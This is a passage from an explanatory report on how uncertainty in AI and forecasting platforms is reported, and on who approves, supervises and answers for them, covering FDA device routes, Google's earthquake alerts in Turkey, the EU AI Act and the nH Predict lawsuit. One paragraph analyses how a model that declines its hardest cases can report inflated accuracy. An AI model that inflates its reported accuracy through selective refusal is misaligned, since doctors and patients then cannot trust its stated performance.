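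How an AI's uncertainty is reported also affects diagnosis. In a 2020 study in *Nature Medicine*, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues asked 302 people, most of them doctors, to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's probability for each of seven diagnoses, but did not improve when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant. Only the full list showed them which alternatives to consider. When the researchers deliberately made the AI's probabilities wrong, even experts did worse, so seeing probabilities did not protect them from automation bias.

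Conformal prediction can also produce a list of possible answers, such as "melanoma or benign mole", that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. In a 2024 randomised trial by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions with lists that grew and shrank with the model's uncertainty than with lists of a fixed length. The participants were not clinicians and the tasks were not medical. In another non-medical experiment, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make their final decisions more accurate. These participants knew little that the model did not, so they could not do much better when they overruled it.

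COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, uses conformal prediction to identify patients unlike those in its training data, and marks them as indeterminate instead of giving a prediction. In a 2024 paper, Aaron Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two emergency departments introduced the model, and reported that deaths in hospital were 1.9 percentage points lower than expected. The study had no randomised comparison group, and it cannot separate the effect of withholding predictions from the effect of the alerts.

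Refusals can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model would be right in 850 of 1,000 cases, or 85%. It declines the 200 hardest, of which it would have got 110 right, and gets 740 of the other 800 right. Its reported accuracy rises to 92.5%, although the model is no better. Patients gain only if doctors get more than 55% of the declined cases right. A provider should therefore report how often its model declines, and the hospital should record what happened to the patients whose cases were declined.

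### The Met Office survey

Public confidence in a forecast also depends on how people think it was made. In a Met Office survey of 6,000 British adults, 87.7% were confident in physics-based forecasting and 49.4% in machine learning, according to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* (2026). The shares who were "very confident" were 30% and 11%, respectively.

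The headline overstates the results, since people who did not say they were confident may have been unsure. The survey asked about methods, so it cannot show how people react to a particular forecast or a stated uncertainty. Still, the gap in confidence does not match the recent record of AI models in forecasting hurricane tracks.

Edward Pope, who led the research, said the Met Office needed to demonstrate the value of new methods "in ways that matter to people". Published scores could do this if they included the failures, because people who hear only of successes cannot judge how reliable a method is.

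### Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey

Google has disclosed a great deal about Android Earthquake Alerts but left users uninformed about the system's worst error. When motion sensors in many Android phones detect similar shaking, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude and warn people the stronger waves have not yet reached. The system sends a "Be Aware" alert for light shaking and a "Take Action" alert for stronger shaking. The "Take Action" alert fills the screen and sounds an alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb.

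A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey at 04:17 on 6 February 2023, and another followed that day. More than 55,000 people died. Google's system detected the first earthquake but estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Each whole unit of magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so even the higher estimate understated the energy released by a factor of more than 20,000.

| | First earthquake | Second earthquake |
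|---|---|---|
| Actual magnitude | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Google's estimate | 4.5–4.9 | 6.1–6.3 |
| Take Action alerts | 469 | 8,158 |
| Be Aware alerts | About 500,000 | Nearly 4 million |

The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that ten million people could have received Google's stronger alert before the first earthquake, with up to 35 seconds of warning. Most people near the epicentre were asleep, and only the stronger alert would have woken them.

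In 2023, BBC reporters spoke to hundreds of people in three cities and found nobody who had received a warning before the first earthquake, according to PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake*. Micah Berman, Google's product lead for the system, replied, "We are confident that this system fired and sent alerts" (quoted by IntelliNews). The statement was true of the half a million weaker alerts, but it left open whether people had received a warning that matched the danger.

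Google's researchers described the system's 2023 failure in Turkey in *Science* in July 2025, more than two years after the earthquake. The paper, *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, reported that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month, with magnitudes up to 7.8. The Turkish earthquake therefore also counts as a successful detection. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), a Google post that accompanied the paper, described alerts in the Philippines, Nepal and Turkey, but its Turkish example was a smaller earthquake in April 2025, and it did not mention the 2023 failure.

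The post also reported that the median error of the first magnitude estimate had fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. Because most earthquakes are small, the median mostly reflects errors on small ones. One estimate among thousands that is wrong by three units would leave the median unchanged. Google could report errors separately for earthquakes above magnitude 7, which are few but cause many of the deaths.

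Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* describes several changes Google made to the system. The software now follows an earthquake for 30 seconds instead of 10 and is more selective about which phones it uses. Phones no longer vibrate when they receive a Be Aware alert, because the vibration interfered with their measurements. When Google re-ran the first earthquake with the new software, the magnitude estimate began at 4.6 and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds. In this rerun, the system generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts.

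This re-run tests the changes on the earthquake that prompted them, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform in the next large one. The first estimate was also still far too low. The damaging waves travel at roughly 3 to 4 km a second, so people closest to the epicentre would have felt them before the estimate had risen much. Another phone-based system, the Earthquake Network app, gave some users up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking in the same earthquake, according to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*. Phones could therefore detect the danger in time for some people, but that app reaches only those who install it.

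Later evidence is more favourable. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 99% and a true positive rate of 90% for the magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025, when the system alerted over 16 million users. That earthquake was too small to test the weakness that appeared at magnitude 7.8. After two powerful earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, people posted hundreds of videos of phones sounding alerts before the shaking began, according to Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026). The videos show that many warnings arrived in time, but not how many people received no warning.

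Google's user survey has the same gap. Of more than 1.5 million people who responded, 85% found their alert very helpful, but only people who received an alert could respond. Mostafa Mousavi, a Google researcher, acknowledged this limit in the Harvard interview and said his team also studies social media posts. Neither source would reliably identify people who slept through a silent alert. Google could look for such people by comparing measured shaking in each district with the alerts it sent there, and publish the result within weeks of every large earthquake.

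*Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Google extended its earthquake alerts from 98 countries and regions to more than 200 in October 2026. Google describes the system as a supplement to national ones, but Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, told the BBC that some countries might decide they don't need their own because Google has one. A government making that choice in 2024 would not have known how badly the system had underestimated the Turkish earthquake.

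### The US order on "gold standard science"

*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, requires US government agencies to report both error and uncertainty. It lists nine qualities that federal science should have, including being reproducible, transparent and "communicative of error and uncertainty". When agencies use scientific information in decisions, staff must document the uncertainties, including how uncertainty passes through any models involved. If the information is likely to substantially affect important policies or private decisions, agencies must also publish the data and models, including source code where applicable, as far as the law allows.

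Documenting how uncertainty passes through flood-forecasting models would mean tracing errors in the rainfall forecast through the river model to the predicted water level. This is good practice, and many scientists had asked for more open data and code for years. The order binds only agencies, so it does not require Google to publish the errors in its alerts or a property-score vendor to publish the errors in its scores.

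Critics object mainly to who enforces the order. Each agency head designates a senior appointee to oversee allegations that staff have broken the rules. That person can have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group Stand Up for Science, warning that political appointees could use these powers to suppress findings they disliked. Every scientific estimate has some uncertainty, so an official who wants to block a pollution limit can always demand more certainty.

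The order also restricts the use of "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. It criticises agencies for relying on a climate scenario with very high emissions. Analysts should say how likely a scenario is, and presenting an extreme one as the expected future would mislead. But under the cost-loss rule, a small chance of a very large loss can justify action. A strict reading of the order could discourage agencies from publishing products like the hurricane centre's surge map, which deliberately shows a level the water will probably not reach.

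Whether the order improves reporting will depend on how appointees use it. If an agency had to keep the original analysis public beside any correction and explain the change, outsiders could check whether the appointee had fixed an error or removed an unwelcome result.

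## Who must approve or supervise a platform

Whether anyone outside the developer must check a platform depends on its purpose and on the country.

Approval before use means that an outside body must accept a platform before anyone may sell it or rely on it for a given purpose. Supervision during use means that an outside body can demand reports, inspect the platform or order a correction. Self-imposed standards are rules that a developer or user sets for itself and can drop. If none of these applies, the platform has no oversight, although general laws against fraud and discrimination still apply.

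| Platform | Approval before use | Supervision during use |
|---|---|---|
| AI that reads X-rays in the United States | FDA | FDA, mainly through reports of harm |
| First Epic sepsis model | None | None, though some hospitals tested it |
| Catastrophe models behind Florida premiums | State commission | State insurance regulator |
| Property risk scores on listing sites | None | None until two states sued |
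| NOAA's AI weather models | NOAA's own managers | NOAA, which publishes accuracy scores |
| Google's earthquake alerts | None in most countries | Google |
| UNEP's methane alerts | None | UNEP, whose analysts check each plume |

### Routes to the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Makers of AI devices have three main routes to market.

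| Route | Kind of device | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the older one, called the predicate |
| De Novo | New in kind, with low or moderate risk | It is safe and effective under controls that later devices must also meet |
| Premarket approval | High risk | It is safe and effective, usually with evidence from clinical trials |

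More than 96% of AI devices take the 510(k) route, according to an American Hospital Association figure in the trade magazine 24x7. A new kind of device authorised through De Novo can open the 510(k) route to similar devices. For example, the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, through De Novo in April 2024, and a competitor can now name it as a predicate.

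Comparing each new device with a predicate can let standards slip. Suppose reviewers accept devices with sensitivity up to two percentage points below their predicate's. After five generations, sensitivity could fall from 95% to 85% without any single drop looking large. The FDA can ask for more evidence at any step, so such a decline is possible but not typical.

### Changes after approval and monitoring after sale

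A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule works less well for a model that is retrained every few months than for a device that rarely changes, such as a scalpel. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes in advance. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain an X-ray model on images from new scanners and release the result only if sensitivity stays above 90% on a fixed set of test images. It could then release a retrained model that meets the plan without a new submission, but would need one to add a new disease.

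The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

After a device is sold, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. These reports work best when a device visibly breaks. If a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 45%, it will miss 15 more of every 100 sepsis cases, but each will look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. To notice the decline, someone has to compare many predictions with patient outcomes.

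The FDA has not generally required manufacturers to monitor AI devices after sale. One group complained that the agency's draft guidance on the life cycle of these devices "encourages, but does not require" such monitoring, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising this guidance is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

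In 2025, the FDA asked how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and received more than 100 comments. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies opposed new requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the companies considered existing quality-control rules sufficient. Those rules require manufacturers to investigate complaints, but a slow loss of accuracy may not lead to any.

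### Clinical evidence and recalls

Many authorised AI devices have little public evidence from patients. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). Only 22 devices had been through a randomised trial. Windecker and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 devices (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) and found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%). Twelve of those studies were randomised.

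Both studies relied on public documents, so some manufacturers may have given the FDA evidence that neither the researchers nor a hospital choosing a device could see.

Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues published a study of AI device recalls in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. Of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 (6.3%) had been recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

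This association is a reason to ask for clinical evidence earlier, but it does not prove that missing evidence caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, possibly because their devices were more widely used and users had more chances to find faults. A recall can also mean that a manufacturer found and corrected a problem, often with a software update, while a faulty device that nobody checks is not recalled.

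### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and users can ask it almost anything. On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. The discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

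The proposed framework rates each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Independence has four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) and MedTech Dive describe examples from the discussion paper.

| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
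|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Tells a patient how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke |

The FDA would judge a conversation by where it could realistically lead, because a chatbot may begin with general facts and end by telling the patient what to do. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive. A tool that sent every patient to an emergency department would also count as harmful.

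A developer cannot test every question that patients might ask, so the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The finished device would first take a set of standard tests, including whether it recognises emergencies, calculates doses correctly, admits uncertainty and gives consistent answers to reworded questions. A developer would then confirm the results in one of five ways:

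- running the device on past patients' records
- running it silently during real care
- having it talk to actors playing patients
- asking clinicians to judge its answers to real cases
- conducting a prospective study, which follows patients from the start

A device with a perfect test score can still make rare dangerous errors. If it gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of dangerous answers is about 0.3%. At that rate, it would give about 300 dangerous answers in 100,000 conversations. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the ones patients will ask.

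Even if a manufacturer changes nothing, its device may change when another company updates the general-purpose model inside it. The FDA would hold the device's manufacturer responsible for testing the finished product. It also suggests a voluntary confidential file in which the model's developer could describe the model's training data, known failures and plans for notifying customers of updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asks how manufacturers should detect updates to the model.

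Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, says the FDA cleared UpDoc's function using a language model in December 2025. Innolitics also says that UpDoc's device talks with the patient but follows fixed rules underneath, which may explain the disagreement.

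### Disagreements in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The most important disagreement is about accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, an option the agency itself raised.

Innolitics supports relying less on studies before launch and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and that the cost of such studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA already allows evidence collected after sale to fill some gaps but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

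Replacing a study with monitoring is safe only if the monitoring would find errors quickly. Suppose a device advises 50,000 patients a month and gives dangerous advice to one in 1,000. If clinicians review 500 randomly chosen conversations that month, they have a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous advice, although 50 patients received it. Reviewing the riskiest conversations first would help, but a monitoring plan needs a calculation like this one before it can replace a study.

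The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts selected digital health companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide therapy by telephone.

Commenters also disagree about who should do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers know their tools best. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". She also expects hospitals to vet the tools they buy.

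The sepsis studies support dividing the work between developers and hospitals. Epic could test its model across many customers, but finding that Michigan needed a much lower alert threshold than Emory required Michigan's own records. A rule that made developers solely responsible for testing would still have to give them access to each hospital's patient outcome data.

Business groups worry more about how the FDA classifies devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports rating devices by independence and harm but says the agency gives no consistent way to place a device on either scale. The Chamber fears that small differences in wording could lead to large differences in requirements, and that manufacturers would then design their products around the boundaries. It also opposes treating a tool as riskier just because patients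 use it.

The Chamber's request for worked examples is reasonable, since the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to Classes I to III. The Chamber's point about patients is weaker. Information to discuss at a later appointment is safer than advice to change a dose today, but in either case a patient is less able than a doctor to recognise a wrong answer.

Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over a device that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Congress gave the agency power over devices, while US states license doctors. Members of an FDA advisory committee raised the problem in 2024, RAPS reported. The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year.

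### Gottlieb's proposal for hospital-built models

Many university hospitals build their own models, but device law was not written for such models. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he would neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

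A hospital that builds a model has the patient records to check it and can correct it quickly, which is a good reason for lighter rules. That reason weakens once other hospitals use the model. Duke's sepsis model had to be tested again in Ohio, and a centre that shares a model with 20 other hospitals is in much the same position as a company selling one.

European law already lets a health institution make and use its own device without the usual certification if it meets basic safety requirements, documents its work and can justify not using an equivalent product on the market. The institution may not transfer the device to another legal entity. This limit is clear, but it also stops a small hospital from borrowing a good model from a larger one.

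### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their developers must manage risks, check training data, keep records, design for human oversight and test accuracy. A system can become high-risk either through product-safety law or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III.

The product-safety route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to check that product. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into this group under EU medical-device law. The outside body is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products.

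| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that informs diagnosis or treatment | Usually | Product-safety route |
| Triage of emergency patients, dispatch of ambulances | Yes | Annex III |
| Public authority's decision on who qualifies for health care | Yes | Annex III |
| Risk assessment and pricing for life or health insurance | Yes | Annex III |
| Safety component in the supply of water or electricity | Yes | Annex III |
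| Pricing of home insurance by flood risk | No | Not listed |
| Public weather forecasts, methane alerts, forest maps | No | Not listed |

The high-risk categories in Annex III of the EU AI Act can treat tools that affect the same people differently. They include software that decides which ambulance goes first, but not a flood forecast that determines where the ambulances wait. Annex III also covers the pricing of private health insurance but does not mention a private insurer's review of individual claims.

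For all the Annex III uses in the table, developers assess their own systems and declare them compliant, so high-risk status does not always require outside approval. Unless a listed system profiles individuals, developers can also declare that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment.

In 2026, the EU postponed these duties. European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under safety law, a year later than planned. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to allow time for technical standards. The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component", so an AI function that only assists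 users or improves performance will not automatically count as one if its failure poses no safety risk.

The delay matters most for platforms that medical-device law doesn't cover. A diagnostic tool still needs its device certificate in the meantime, but a model that sets health insurance prices has no equivalent check under the Act until December 2027.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, governs US federal agencies' own use of AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using it, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

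The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosis, treatment and safety-critical functions of dams and emergency services. Weather forecasting is not on the list, so NOAA has to apply the general definition. A forecaster who weighs an AI model against several others could say that none of them is the principal basis for a warning, even if the AI model's output usually determines the decision.

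Agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses. In December 2024, under an earlier rule with similar categories, they listed more than 1,700 and marked 227 (about 13%) as affecting rights or safety. Each agency classifies its own uses, so a low count may mean that the agency's AI is harmless or that the agency reads the definition narrowly.

NOAA's past entries include ProbSR, which estimates the probability that a road is below freezing. Whether it is high-impact depends on how the highway department uses it. If managers rely on ProbSR alone to decide where to salt, it is a principal basis for a safety decision, but a state makes that decision and the memorandum binds only federal agencies.

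The Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 inventory described a trial model for choosing which hazardous waste producers to inspect. The model was 47% more effective at finding violations than the agency's existing method. As with China's enforcement leads, that figure does not show how many violations the model missed.

Aidala and Hansen (2025) report in *Environmental AI in 2025* that the agency has published a compliance plan under the memorandum and that its regional offices have tried using data to choose which sites to inspect. The agency stresses that inspectors and scientists make the final decisions. This helps it argue that the AI is not the principal basis for enforcement, though inspectors cannot correct mistakes about sites they never visit. Aidala and Hansen, who work for a law firm that advises regulated companies, add that the agency has no comprehensive guidance on how to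 record a model's influence or let companies challenge it.

### Weather services and private forecasters

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for observing weather, exchanging data and checking forecasts. Centres that supply global forecasts under its prediction system must send standard accuracy scores to a lead centre, which publishes them for comparison. The WMO cannot fine a weather service or license a company. Its founding convention requires member countries to do their utmost to follow its technical decisions, but a country that finds one impracticable need only explain why.

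National weather services mostly approve their own models. NOAA runs a new model alongside the old one and compares the results before its managers decide whether to adopt it. Private forecasters in the United States need no general licence. They can publish a forecast from an untested model, and they do not have to publish the model's accuracy scores.

Japan is stricter. Companies need permission from the Japan Meteorological Agency to provide forecasts and must employ certified forecasters. The law generally reserves official warnings for the agency.

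### Whether daily scoring can replace approval

Existing rules do not reserve prior approval for platforms whose outcomes take a long time to appear. They therefore do not fit one defence of the difference between the sectors, which is that forecasts need no prior approval because anyone can check them against the next day's weather, while a medical error may harm patients long before anyone notices.

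| | Outcome known within days | Outcome slow or hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | Weather services for airlines, continuous glucose monitors | AI that reads mammograms, Florida's catastrophe models |
| No outside approval | Public weather forecasts, forecasts of flu admissions | Property risk scores, the cost-based health score |

Airlines in the United States must use weather reports from the National Weather Service or another approved source, and the EU requires providers of aviation weather to hold a certificate. In health, research teams send the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention weekly forecasts of flu admissions, and the agency publicly scores them against the actual numbers. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model, which had neither FDA authorisation nor public scores.

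Environmental regulators also require approval when an output has legal force. American states must use air monitors approved by the Environmental Protection Agency when they decide whether a district meets national standards. A company applying for an air pollution permit must generally use one of the agency's preferred models to predict how the pollution will spread. Under the Super Emitter Program, which the agency now plans to rescind, outside groups could report large methane leaks only if the agency had certified the groups and approved their technology. UNEP sends alerts about similar leaks without such approval, but they do not oblige an operator to act.

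Whether a platform's output is legally binding explains the existing rules better than how quickly feedback arrives, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the platform can do. A property score is not binding and can still cost a seller thousands of dollars. Google's earthquake alerts are not binding either, but the system underestimated the Turkish earthquake, and the people who slept through it could not have learned from a daily accuracy score that this would happen.

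Daily scoring can also favour a model that is worse on the most dangerous days. Suppose an old model's temperature forecasts are wrong by 1 degree on 364 days and by 3 degrees on one record-breaking day. A new model is wrong by 0.95 degrees on the ordinary days and by 6 degrees on the record day. The new model has the lower average error over the year (0.96 degrees against 1.01), although its error on the record day is twice as large. A weather service could catch this by testing the new model on past extremes before switching to it and setting a separate limit for those errors.

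## Who answers for a wrong recommendation

Approval and supervision determine who checks a platform, but not who must remedy the harm its advice causes. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear consequences if it was wrong. These duties may fall entirely on people who had no part in the error.

### Causing, explaining, correcting and paying

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and many had their hours cut. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that researchers had designed the algorithm, a software company had implemented it, and a state agency had applied the results. During a lawsuit, one of the designers found that the program used a version of the algorithm that did not account for problems related to diabetes.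 A separate error concerning cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours.

The company had introduced the diabetes error but needed the designer to explain it. Only the state could restore the patients' hours, and the patients went without them in the meantime. Other platforms divide the work similarly.

| Party | Error it can cause | What it can correct | When it may have to pay |
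|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Wrong terrain height on a flood map | Its own data | Mostly if a contract requires it |
| Developer | Predicting cost instead of illness | The model, for every customer | Under product liability law or a contract |
| Deploying institution | Copying another hospital's alert threshold | Settings, staffing, whether to use the model at all | If it was negligent |
| Individual user | Ignoring a sound alert | One decision | If the care was negligent |

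### The dispute over generative AI devices

Vaidya reported that provider groups have asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. An issue brief from the American Medical Association, which represents physicians, gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities and holds each accountable for its own part, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

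The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to test devices on specific tasks under defined conditions of use. It also wants the agency to consider whether a person reviews the output before any clinical action, and how qualified that person is. Under this approach, a developer might need less evidence if a doctor checks the output, so patients would depend more on the doctor. That is reasonable only if somebody has shown that doctors catch the device's errors, and doctors often miss them because of automation bias.

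Both sides are right that some errors are outside their control. A developer cannot stop a hospital from running an old version or choosing a poor threshold, and a doctor cannot inspect a model's training data. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. By that test, Epic would answer for using antibiotic orders as an input to its first sepsis model, a hospital for copying a threshold without checking it, and a doctor for overlooking an obvious symptom.

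The FDA can require a developer to test and monitor a device, but courts decide who pays in malpractice cases, mostly under state law. A purchase contract can also shift the cost, for example by making the hospital cover any damages the developer has to pay.

### When a clinician follows or overrides wrong advice

To win a malpractice case, a patient must usually prove that the care fell below what a reasonably competent clinician would have provided, and that this caused an injury. Nicholson Price and colleagues applied this test to AI advice in *JAMA* in 2019.

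| AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right for this patient | No injury | Injury, probably liable |
| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Injury, probably not liable | No injury |
| Unusual care, right for this patient | No injury | Injury, probably not liable |
| Unusual care, wrong for this patient | Injury, probably liable | No injury |

A doctor is probably liable only after departing from standard care, whatever the software advised. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has reason to use AI only to confirm usual practice and to ignore any other advice it gives, even when that advice could be better. Liability will change if using a particular tool becomes part of standard care.

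Jurors may not follow the test exactly. In a study published in 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues described treatment decisions to 2,000 American adults. Participants judged a doctor more reasonable for following AI advice to give standard care, but rejecting AI advice to give unusual care brought no similar protection. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI tool had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the tool had missed it too. If a hospital stores every alert, its records can therefore be used as evidence against doctors who override correct ones.

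Patients can sue the developer under product liability law, usually by arguing that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Many courts also accept that a manufacturer has met its duty to warn if it warned the doctor. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, blocks most state-law claims about a device. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which generally doesn't give this protection.

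The EU has made these claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if the developer fails to disclose court-ordered evidence. The directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it could help a patient injured by a missed diagnosis but not a seller whose house lost value because of a wrong flood score.

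### The nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Many of them choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth. naviHealth's nH Predict algorithm compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

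*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lawsuit that families brought against UnitedHealth in November 2023. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families allege that the company used an algorithm to override doctors' judgement while knowing that patients who appealed usually won.

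UnitedHealth denies this. It has said that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care but does not make coverage decisions, which are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, cites internal documents that cast doubt on how freely staff could depart from the prediction. In 2023, naviHealth set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is under five hours. If the target applied to the average across patients, staff could still extend one person's stay, but only by shortening others'.

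The widely quoted "90% error rate" is weaker evidence. The families allege that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for refusals as a whole.

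In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith. The plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the case now depends more on who made those decisions than on how accurate the algorithm was. By September 2026, the families had forced the company to turn over internal information, according to Potter, but their allegations remained unproven.

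Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool. Patients suing Cigna allege that its doctors refused claims in batches at about one a second, which would leave no time to consider a patient's records.

Few patients contest refusals by any of these insurers. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients or doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed only about 10% of all refusals.

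### How WISeR pays for refusals

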